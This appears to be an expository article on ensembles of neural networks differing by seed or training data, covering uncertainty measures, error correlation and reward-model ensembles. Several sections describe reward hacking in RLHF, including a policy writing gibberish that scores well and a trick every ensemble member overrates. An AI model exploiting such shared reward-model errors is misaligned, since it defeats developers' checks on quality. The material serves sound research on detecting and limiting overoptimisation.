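# Ensembles that differ by random seed or by training data: diversity and its limits

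## What ensemble members can differ in, and what their disagreement is used for

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that all make the same kind of prediction. People build ensembles because the average of several members' predictions tends to be more accurate than one member's prediction, and because the members' disagreement, meaning how far their predictions differ on an input, serves as a sign of uncertainty.

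Suppose a hospital trains five neural networks on the same ten thousand labelled X-rays, each to estimate the probability that a bone is broken. Their estimates are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 for one new image, and 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 for another. Because the networks disagree so much about the second image, a doctor has good reason to look at it herself.

The five networks had identical data, so their differences come from chance. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly after each small batch of examples, and the examples arrive in random order. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. A new seed leads to different final weights, and often to different answers on hard cases.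 Members that differ only in their seed form a seed ensemble, commonly called a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a way to measure a network's uncertainty, with five members as the default.

Averaging helps because errors cancel. If each of five networks is wrong on 20% of images and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only about 6%. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, give the general bound: if errors are independent and members do better than chance, the error of the vote goes to zero as the ensemble grows. They note that independence is an idealisation. If all five networks instead fail on the same images, the vote still has a 20% error rate, and the shared errors produce no disagreement.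 Where a real ensemble falls between these extremes depends on what its members differ in.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward models

Language models are trained in two stages, each with its own random choices. In pretraining, a network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. Any number of models can be fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

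A reward model is a model that has learned from human preferences to score the outputs of another model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe the usual construction. The developer copies the pretrained weights, replaces the final layer with a new, randomly initialised one that outputs a single number, and fine-tunes the network on comparisons in which a person picked the better of two answers. The score $r$ relates to those choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, is

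$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

### The sources of difference, in the order of training

Ensemble members can differ in their pretraining seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The seed set both a copy's initial weights and the sample of text it saw, so the two varied together. They call a set of reward models built on different copies a pretrain ensemble. Its members still share the corpus the samples were drawn from, the training objective, the architecture and all of the preference data.

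Data order matters in both stages. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that a network's error surface has many local minima, and that the initial weights and the order of the examples affect which one training reaches. Two members that differ only in data order share the same starting weights and examples.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models in groups of five with identical data and settings but different fine-tuning seeds. The seed changed only the initial weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the comparisons. The members of such a group, called a finetune ensemble, share everything from pretraining. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, also covers ensembles whose members share even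 more, with several small scoring heads on top of a single pretrained network. When that network is frozen, every member works from the same internal representation of the text.

Resampling gives each member different training data. A bootstrap sample is a set of $N$ examples drawn with replacement from a dataset of $N$, so some examples appear twice or more and others not at all. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, which trains one model on each bootstrap sample and averages their predictions. With cross-validation folds, the developer cuts the dataset into, say, five parts and trains on the other four, leaving out a different part for each member. A disjoint split trains each member only on its own part. All three methods produce a resampled ensemble.

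Even with a disjoint split, the examples come from one collection effort, with the same annotators, instructions and kinds of input. If annotators systematically favour long answers, they do so in every part. The members may also have much in common from before fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on non-overlapping preference data, but both started from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues think this limited how far the two could differ.

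A developer could also divide preference data by person, so that each member learns from different people. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. If two people agree at that rate, reward models trained on their separate verdicts about the same pairs would receive opposite labels on 25 to 40% of them. More data of the same kind would shrink differences caused by small samples, but it would not remove differences caused by what the two people value. The two models may still share pretrained weights, prompts and candidate answers.

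Finally, members can differ in architecture, the number and arrangement of a network's layers, which developers fix before training. Most ensembles use a single architecture, and Hauptvogel and Igel reserve the term "deep ensemble" for networks that share one. Members with different architectures can still learn from the same examples and labels, including the errors in them.

### How much data two members share

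The overlap between bootstrap samples follows from a short calculation. The chance that a single draw misses a given example is $1 - 1/N$, and the chance that all $N$ draws miss it is $(1-1/N)^N$. The logarithm of that quantity is $N\ln(1-1/N)$, which tends to $-1$ as $N$ grows, so

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \;\to\; 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632.$$

A bootstrap sample holds about 63.2% of the distinct examples in the dataset. Two samples are independent, so the chance that both contain a given example is $0.632^2$, or about 40%. Roughly 13.5% of the dataset appears in neither.

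With five folds, each member is trained without a different fifth of the data, so any two members share three fifths of the data. Gleave and Irving used a simpler scheme than the true bootstrap. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member is trained on about half of the data and two members share about a quarter of the data.

| Scheme | Share of the dataset one member sees | Share that two given members both see | Share of one member's examples that the other also saw |
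|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Five folds | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Bootstrap samples | 63.2% | 40% | 63.2% |
| Weights of 2 or 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Two disjoint halves | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Reducing the overlap between members' training sets leaves each member with less data. With five disjoint parts, each member would get a fifth of the dataset, and a network usually gets worse with fewer examples. Coste and colleagues therefore gave every member all the data, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did the same after bagging made their results worse. As a compromise, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, drew a random positive weight for every example, so that every member kept all the examples and members differed only in how much each example counted.

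### Measuring disagreement

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, which Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe in *probly* as unpredictable even to someone who knew its true probabilities. For example, the toss of a coin known to be fair has only aleatoric uncertainty. According to Jain and Bates, more examples of the same kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires richer information about each case.

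A single probability of 0.5 is consistent with either kind. An ensemble can help to separate them, and the standard tool is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. It builds on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The exact quantity requires a probability distribution over all possible models. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the version for an ensemble of $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$:

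$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The first term, the entropy of the average prediction, represents total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the members' predictions, represents noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

If two members give a broken bone probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, with an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each member's own entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$ nats, so $I \approx 0.693 - 0.325 \approx 0.37$ nats. If both members instead give 0.5, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so $I = 0$. The pooled prediction is the same in both cases, even though the members are fairly confident and disagree in the first case and are both maximally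 uncertain in the second.

Variance is a simpler measure of disagreement than mutual information. If two members predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of the outcome is 0.25, which is the sum of the average noise within the members (0.09) and the variance between them (0.16). Mutual information roughly tracks the variance between members but gives it more weight when predictions are near 0 or 1. Predictions of 0.01 and 0.05 yield about nine times as much mutual information as predictions of 0.48 and 0.52, although the variance between members is the same. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures match best when each member's predicted distribution is close to a bell curve of roughly constant width.

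Neither number directly measures ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information is not at its maximum when it arguably should be. It is about 0.19 nats when members' predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common picture of knowing nothing, but 0.69 when half the members predict 0 and the other half predict 1. Mutual information therefore responds more to conflict between members than to lack of knowledge. The compute needed for training also usually keeps $M$ between five and ten, which is too few to cover the range of plausible models well.

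Bradley–Terry training of reward models depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the loss. Two members could therefore rank all answers identically and still give scores ten points apart. Without a correction, part of the apparent disagreement comes from these arbitrary offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) rescaled each member's scores before averaging them.

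### Lowering a score, choosing what to label, deferring to a person

The first use belongs to the way developers optimise language models against reward models. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model produces $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights do not change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they do: training pushes the language model, called the policy in this setting, towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point,

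$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is its starting version. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved, and researchers use it as a common scale for how hard they have optimised. For best-of-$n$ it is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 8.4 nats for $n=12{,}500$, the largest value Coste and colleagues used.

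Both methods favour high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Reward hacking is gaining a high score by exploiting such errors. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which the policy ended up writing gibberish that scored well. Typically, true quality rises with the score at first, then falls as the score keeps climbing, a pattern Coste and colleagues call overoptimisation. Optimisation also leads the policy to produce text unlike anything in the preference data, and the reward model is least reliable on such text.

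If the members of an ensemble make different errors, their disagreement can show where a high score is suspect. Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give answer B 1.8. A has the higher mean, 2 against 1.8. Coste and colleagues tested two rules that are more cautious than taking the mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, which is 1 for A and 1.8 for B. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. A's variance is 4, so with a multiplier of 0.5 its score drops to 0, while B's stays at 1.8. B scores higher under both rules. Neither rule would help if all five members had given A a 6. *RewardUQ* reports that other developers drop the uncertain samples from training.

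Disagreement can also help choose which examples to label next, a practice known as active learning. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed requesting labels where mutual information is highest, meaning the pooled prediction is uncertain but individual models are confident. A rule based on total uncertainty would keep requesting labels for examples whose outcomes are inherently random, such as coin tosses. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement when collecting human preferences about simulated robots and Atari games. They trained an ensemble of reward models on bootstrap samples and showed people the pairs of video clips on which the members' predicted preferences varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse in some tasks.

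The hospital uses disagreement to decide when to defer to a person, so the system handles only the cases it is sure of. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the person with a slower and stronger language model, which judged only the comparisons on which the reward model was uncertain. This did better than sending it the same number of comparisons chosen at random.

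An ensemble's uncertainty estimates are not always worth the extra computation. Hofman and colleagues let image classifiers abstain on their most uncertain cases and measured accuracy on the rest. A single network, using its own probabilities to measure uncertainty, was highly competitive. But a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting images of a kind absent from the training data. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, since one network's probabilities can reflect a noisy outcome but carry little information about whether another network, trained just as well, would have given a different answer.

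## What theory says disagreement can and cannot measure

How much an ensemble gains from averaging depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate, and a short calculation gives the amount.

### How correlation limits averaging

Let $e_j$ be the error of member $j$, meaning its prediction minus the true value, and suppose that each member's errors average zero over the inputs of interest. There are $J$ members, each with error variance $s^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $r$ (a correlation here, not a reward score). The error of the ensemble is the mean of the members' errors, $\bar e$. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances of $s^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $rs^2$, so

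$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{Js^2 + J(J-1)rs^2}{J^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,r\right).$$

With independent errors, $r=0$ and the variance is $s^2/J$. With any other $r$, the effective ensemble size is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}.$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) traces the formula to survey sampling, where people from the same town or household tend to answer alike and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people.

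Five members are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.8, and to about 2.3 if they correlate at 0.3. Adding members soon stops helping, because the effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the error correlation. Going from five members to twenty raises the effective size from 1.19 to 1.23 at a correlation of 0.8, where the limit is 1.25, and from 2.3 to 3.0 at a correlation of 0.3, where the limit is 3.3.

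So a developer who already has five members gains more from lowering $r$ than from training another fifteen. An obvious way to lower $r$ is to give each member different data, but $s^2$ is also in the formula, and it usually rises when each member sees fewer distinct examples. The table compares two ensembles of five, using invented numbers.

| | Same data, new seeds | Resampled data |
|---|---|---|
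| Error variance of one member, $s^2$ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Correlation of errors, $r$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Effective ensemble size | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Error variance of the ensemble | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The resampled ensemble has more disagreement and a larger effective size, but its predictions are worse. With members this much weaker, resampling would have to lower the correlation to 0.43 to match the seed ensemble. The resampled ensemble would still be worse with more members, because as $J$ grows, the error variance approaches $rs^2$, which is 0.60 for the seed ensemble and 0.625 for the resampled one.

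Whether resampling the training data helps an ensemble depends on how much accuracy each member loses by not seeing the examples left out of its sample. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) notes that bagging almost always helps models too small to fit their training data perfectly, while several experiments found that it can harm ensembles of networks large enough to memorise the data.

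The disagreement row comes from an identity that holds on every single input: the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their predictions around that mean. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r),$$

where $D$ is the disagreement. The difference between the members' average loss and the loss of their pooled prediction is called the spread, and for squared error it is exactly $D$. A developer who deploys the pooled prediction saves this amount. A developer who trains five members and then deploys one at random does not, and for that developer the 0.32 is a measure of how much depends on the draw.

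### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

A simple model of correlated errors splits each one into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, so that $e_j = c + u_j$, with all the parts independent of one another. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

In the table's seed ensemble, the shared part has variance 0.6 and the individual part 0.4. Averaging shrinks only the individual part, which is also the only part that disagreement depends on.

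An ensemble whose members disagree more can therefore be more accurate than one whose members disagree less. If five members have a shared error variance of 0.9 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their expected disagreement is 0.08 and their mean has an error variance of 0.92. If they have no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, their expected disagreement rises to 0.8, but the error variance of their mean falls to 0.2.

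Perhaps some cleverer statistic could recover $c$, for instance the correlation between the members' scores. But good reward models give correlated scores anyway, because they all respond to the quality of the answer. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of the scores can separate the two causes. Write member $j$'s score for answer $a$ as $q(a) + e_j(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the true quality. Now take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the possible answers, and define a second world in which

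$$q'(a) = q(a) + h(a), \qquad e'_j(a) = e_j(a) - h(a).$$

The errors still average zero. The two changes cancel in the sum, so every member gives every answer the same score as before. Anything computed from the scores is therefore unchanged, including the variance, the mutual information and the lowest score. But the shared error has changed by $-h(a)$, where $h$ is arbitrary.

Suppose half of all answers are short and half are long, and five reward models score the short ones at about 2 and the long ones at about 6. The long answers may in fact be four points better. But it could also be that the short answers deserve 6 and the long ones 2, and all five models have learned to reward length. In this second case, $h$ is 4 for short answers and $-4$ for long ones. The scores and the small differences between models are identical in both cases, but the true ranking is reversed.

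The proof holds for any number of members, however they came to differ. They can be reseeded networks, networks trained on disjoint data or models from rival companies. Different training data may well make $c$ smaller, but we can't confirm this from the members' scores.

To estimate the shared error, a developer needs either an assumption about its form or a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human verdicts or an exact check of a mathematical answer. If the outside measure has independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, comparing every member with it adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance of their apparent errors, just as a shared error would. With $\tau^2=0.3$, the seed ensemble's error variance of 0.68 would appear to be 0.98.

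Afrin and Shihab remove this distortion by using a second outside measure whose noise is independent of the first measure's noise. They take the covariance between the errors relative to one measure and the errors relative to the other, so the noise cancels on average. In a simulation with a true value of 0.625, their estimate was within 0.002 of that value at every noise level. They think the independence assumption is most credible when the two measures work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate model.

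Disagreement also fails to measure an ensemble's full error in prediction problems outside reward modelling. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, split a model's expected risk, for a wide class of loss functions, into disagreement, the average entropy of the members' predictions, and a bias term for the distance between the pooled prediction and the truth. Disagreement and entropy can be computed from the model's outputs alone, but the bias term requires the true distribution, which is normally unknown.

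Bias that disagreement misses can also show up in the noise estimate. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble to predict the height of a curve and the noise around it. On the left of their synthetic dataset, the curve oscillates quickly and the noise is close to zero. The training penalty on complex functions kept the networks from following the oscillations, and they all missed the curve in a similar way. Their agreement made the estimated epistemic uncertainty low, and the distance between their predictions and the data made the estimated noise high. Someone reading these two estimates would conclude that nothing more can be learned in that region, although a better-fitting model would remove most of the error.

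### How selection magnifies the error that remains

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the winning answer tends to be one that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the ensemble overrates it. Let $K$ be the number of answers to one prompt, and $z_k$ the error of the ensemble's mean score on answer $k$. The error on the winning answer is at most the largest of the $K$ errors, so it is enough to bound the expected value of that largest error.

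The central assumption is that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a bell curve of variance $v$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. The exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of all the exponentials, so for any positive $\lambda$

$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

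The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{overstatement of the chosen answer}] \;\le\; \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

If the ensemble's scores for a prompt are all too high by the same constant, that constant adds to the error but doesn't change which answer scores highest.

A second bound limits the true quality lost by picking the wrong answer. The chosen answer scores at least as high as the best answer, so the loss cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors. The expected loss is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

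For Gaussian errors, $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error. The five-member ensemble has $v = 0.68$, which bounds the overstatement at 1.94 for 16 answers and 2.75 for 256. A single member with a variance of 1 has bounds of 2.35 and 3.33. In both cases, squaring the number of answers multiplies the bound by $\sqrt 2$. The ensemble's bound reaches 2.35 at about 59 answers, compared with 16 for the single member. This gain is modest for five times the computation, and shared error limits it. With infinitely many members at the same correlation, the bound would reach 2.35 at about 102 answers.

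When the errors are independent and Gaussian, the expected maximum approaches $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, so no bound on the expected largest error can grow more slowly with $K$. The bounds for the chosen answer are looser. To check the mathematics in a setting where its assumptions hold, Afrin and Shihab simulated Gaussian errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and $K$. Average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and average lost quality was at most 12% of its bound.

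Reward hacking may violate the assumption about large errors. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that makes every member overrate it by 50 points, and that the ensemble is otherwise exact. The error variance is only about 0.25. Using that as $v$ with 12,500 answers gives a bound of 2.2 points, but a search of that size has about a 71% chance of finding the trick and overstating the winner by 50. The theorem's bound does not apply here because these errors are not sub-Gaussian with $v=0.25$. A developer cannot determine $v$ from variances and correlations measured on ordinary answers, and Afrin and Shihab warn that covariance alone does not establish the tail condition.

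The guarantee also assumes that the error condition holds for the answers the search produces. It extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided the condition still holds given the search's full history. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, because a policy that finds the trick will produce it repeatedly, and the errors then no longer average zero.

### A model with two weights

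For a seed ensemble, the shared error includes error due to the particular dataset that all the networks were trained on. If we collected the dataset afresh many times and trained a network on each version, the prediction for a given input would vary partly because of the data and partly because of the seed. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that averaging $m$ reseeded networks divides the seed part of this variance by $m$ and leaves the data part unchanged. Disagreement between those networks reflects only the seed part, and resampling the training data is an attempt to capture the data part as well.

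A model small enough to solve by hand shows where this works. It predicts $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Both weights start at random values with mean zero and variance $a^2$, and gradient descent trains them to lower the squared error. The dataset has two examples, both with input $(1,0)$, with labels 0 and 2.

Training moves $w_1$ to 1, the average label, wherever it began. It never changes $w_2$, which has no effect on the error because $x_2$ is zero in both examples. Every seed therefore predicts 1 at $(1,0)$, so disagreement there is zero.

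A bootstrap sample of this dataset has labels 0 and 0 with probability 1/4, 0 and 2 with probability 1/2, and 2 and 2 with probability 1/4. The corresponding predictions at $(1,0)$ are 0, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.5. If each label really comes from a fair toss between 0 and 2, the average of two labels also has a variance of 0.5 across datasets, so the bootstrap variance reflects real uncertainty that did not show up under reseeding.

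At $(0,1)$ each member predicts its own initial value of $w_2$. The variance of these predictions is $a^2$ when the members differ only by seed, and it is still $a^2$ if each member also gets its own bootstrap sample.

| Input | Prediction after training | Variance across seeds | Variance across bootstrap samples with new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | average label | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(0,1)$ | initial $w_2$ | $a^2$ | $a^2$ |
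| $(1,1)$ | average label plus initial $w_2$ | $a^2$ | $0.5+a^2$ |

The data contain no information about $w_2$, so some disagreement at $(0,1)$ is appropriate, but the developer chose its size before training. With $a=1$ the variance is 1, and with $a=0.1$ it is 0.01. If all the weights start at zero, every member predicts 0 there and the variance is 0. Resampling can make the comparison between inputs even more misleading. With $a=0.1$, the resampled ensemble has fifty times as much variance at the familiar input as at the one missing from its data.

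Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues from results of this type that ensemble disagreement tracks optimisation instead of epistemic uncertainty. One of the paper's theorems is the general form of the $(0,1)$ case. Take a linear model with more weights than examples and labels without noise, trained by gradient descent from random weights of variance $a^2$. The variance across seeds at an input $x$ is

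$$a^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. A Bayesian who starts from a prior variance of $\tau^2$ for each true weight arrives at $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. The ensemble is off by a factor of $(a/\tau)^2$, which can be as large or as small as the developer likes. Young trained ensembles of 256 members with 60 weights and 20 examples, and their variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. It equalled the Bayesian value only where $a$ happened to equal $\tau$.

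Both formulas contain the factor $\lVert Px\rVert^2$, however, so in this setting the seed ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian does, even when its variances are far from correct. A developer needs only the ranking to choose which examples to label next or which cases to hand to a doctor. The scale matters when a developer subtracts a multiple of the variance from a reward score, because it determines the size of the penalty. The ranking is also guaranteed only when the labels have no noise. In the two-weight model, for example, the members of a seed ensemble agree completely on $(1,0)$ after training on two contradictory examples.

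### When every seed reaches the same answer

Reseeding gave no spread at $(1,0)$ because only one value of $w_1$ minimises the training error. The same happens in any problem with a single solution, provided training reaches it, because every seed starts from different weights but ends at the same ones. Ordinary linear regression with plenty of examples has a single solution, so reseeded models would agree perfectly whether they were trained on fifty examples or fifty million.

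Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the mutual information estimated from bootstrap samples to the true Bayesian value tends to 1 as the dataset grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that exactly one setting of the model's weights gives the true probabilities. They illustrate the result with a logistic regression that has two weights. The predictions of 100 models fitted to bootstrap samples looked very similar to those of 100 models drawn from the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data.

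Their analysis also shows what mutual information responds to in such a model. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability $p$, it is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability. The variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, so twice the data means about half the epistemic uncertainty. The denominator explains why the same variance counts for more when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

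Young proves a collapse theorem for networks trained on many simulated problems so that they can make predictions for a new problem from its examples. If a single prediction rule minimises the expected loss over all those problems, and training converges to it, disagreement between seeds goes to zero. The epistemic uncertainty does not change, because it is a property of the problem.

In Young's example, each problem has a hidden coin toss. The examples all come from region 0, where labels are equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the toss. The question is about region 1, where a label is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the toss. The examples don't reveal the toss, so the best possible prediction is 0.5, and a well-trained network and all its copies trained from other random seeds predict 0.5.

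The true epistemic uncertainty here is 0.368 nats, which is the mutual information of an ensemble in which half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. As the members improved, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end.

Resampling the examples from region 0 would not bring it back, because no combination of them carries information about the hidden toss. A bootstrap sample imitates a fresh draw of the same kind of data, so it can only expose uncertainty that such a draw would affect. In a version of the example without noise, a single label from region 1 would reveal the result of the toss, but a million more from region 0 would not. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data removes, and Young concludes that this definition has to specify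 which data. Agreement in an ensemble may therefore mean that the members have learned the answer, or that they have all learned the same sensible hedged prediction.

### From solvable models to deep networks

An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on one dataset, matches neither of Young's two cases. Many settings of a network's weights fit the data about equally well, so different seeds produce different predictions. The starting weights also influence what the network learns from the data, whereas in the linear model they persist only in directions the data do not constrain. Young places practical ensembles between the two cases, which is plausible but not a theorem.

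Random-feature models come somewhat closer to real networks. Their hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. Dern and colleagues studied ensembles of such models in which every member has the same training data, its own random features, and more features than training examples. They proved that the average of infinitely many members equals a single, infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared change in the prediction when one member is replaced by the infinitely wide model.

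This variance is proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, as many earlier proofs assumed. Without that assumption, the proportionality can fail, so even in the linear model the variance may not rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. Dern and colleagues fitted models with 200 features to six data points, using ReLU, an activation function common in real networks. The ensemble's variance and the Bayesian variance differed substantially across the range of inputs.

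Other work starts from networks so wide that their training is almost linear. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) approximates the variance of an ensemble of such networks as a sum of several terms. It shows that, under mild conditions, these terms also contribute to the variance when wide enough networks are trained nonlinearly. A developer cannot use this kind of result to determine whether a particular network is wide enough.

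The variance identity and the argument about shared error assume nothing about training, so they apply to a deep network as fully as to a model with two weights. The bootstrap theorem assumes a single correct setting of the weights, an assumption that Jain and Bates concede can look tenuous for deep networks. To explain why reseeding works, they split the bootstrap estimate into a seed part and a data part, and they rely on experiments to show which part is larger.

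Young's theorems and those of Dern and colleagues are most useful as counterexamples. They show that disagreement can be zero, or any size the developer likes, while the true uncertainty stays fixed, so disagreement cannot be a measure of epistemic uncertainty in general. It may still be useful for a given image classifier or reward model if it is larger on the inputs the model gets wrong. A proof also cannot give the value of $r$ for five reseeded networks. If $r$ is 0.3, they are equivalent to 2.3 independent members, and if it is 0.8, to 1.2. Estimating $r$ requires comparing the members' predictions with true labels, or something close to them.

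## Trials that compare reseeded members with resampled ones

A researcher can test whether resampling helps by training a seed ensemble and a resampled one on the same task, then comparing their pooled predictions on held-out labelled examples. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) made this comparison in *Why M Heads are Better than One* for convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition.

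### Image classifiers

The networks classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and larger ones from ImageNet, which has 1,000. Members of the seed ensembles trained on the same images from different starting weights, while members of the bagged ensembles started from the same weights and each trained on its own bootstrap sample. A third set of ensembles varied both. The ensembles had four members on CIFAR and five on ImageNet, and Lee and colleagues ran each comparison three times. The table shows average accuracy in percent. CaffeNet and Network in Network are published architectures.

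| Dataset and network | One network | New initial weights | Bootstrap samples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Ensembles whose members had new initial weights outperformed those trained on bootstrap samples in every comparison, by 2.3 to 9.1 points, and the standard deviation between repetitions never exceeded half a point. In Lee and colleagues' own figures, the bagged Network in Network scored almost four points below the single network on ImageNet, although they write that every ensemble outperformed its single network.

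The bagged members were individually less accurate than members trained on all the images. Lee and colleagues also report oracle accuracy, the share of images that at least one member gets right, which on CIFAR-10 was 89.9% for both kinds of ensemble. Since the bagged members were weaker but jointly covered as many images, their correct answers must have overlapped less, so bagging did add diversity here. The pooled prediction was still worse, and Lee and colleagues suspect that some members were confidently wrong and skewed the average. The pattern was much the same with CaffeNet. With Network in Network, however, bagging also lowered oracle accuracy, from 78.6% to 75.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.6% to 67.8% on ImageNet.

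Giving the bagged members different initial weights as well changed accuracy by less than 0.6 points in three of the four cases (last column of the table). A second source of randomness usually added little once members already differed in one respect.

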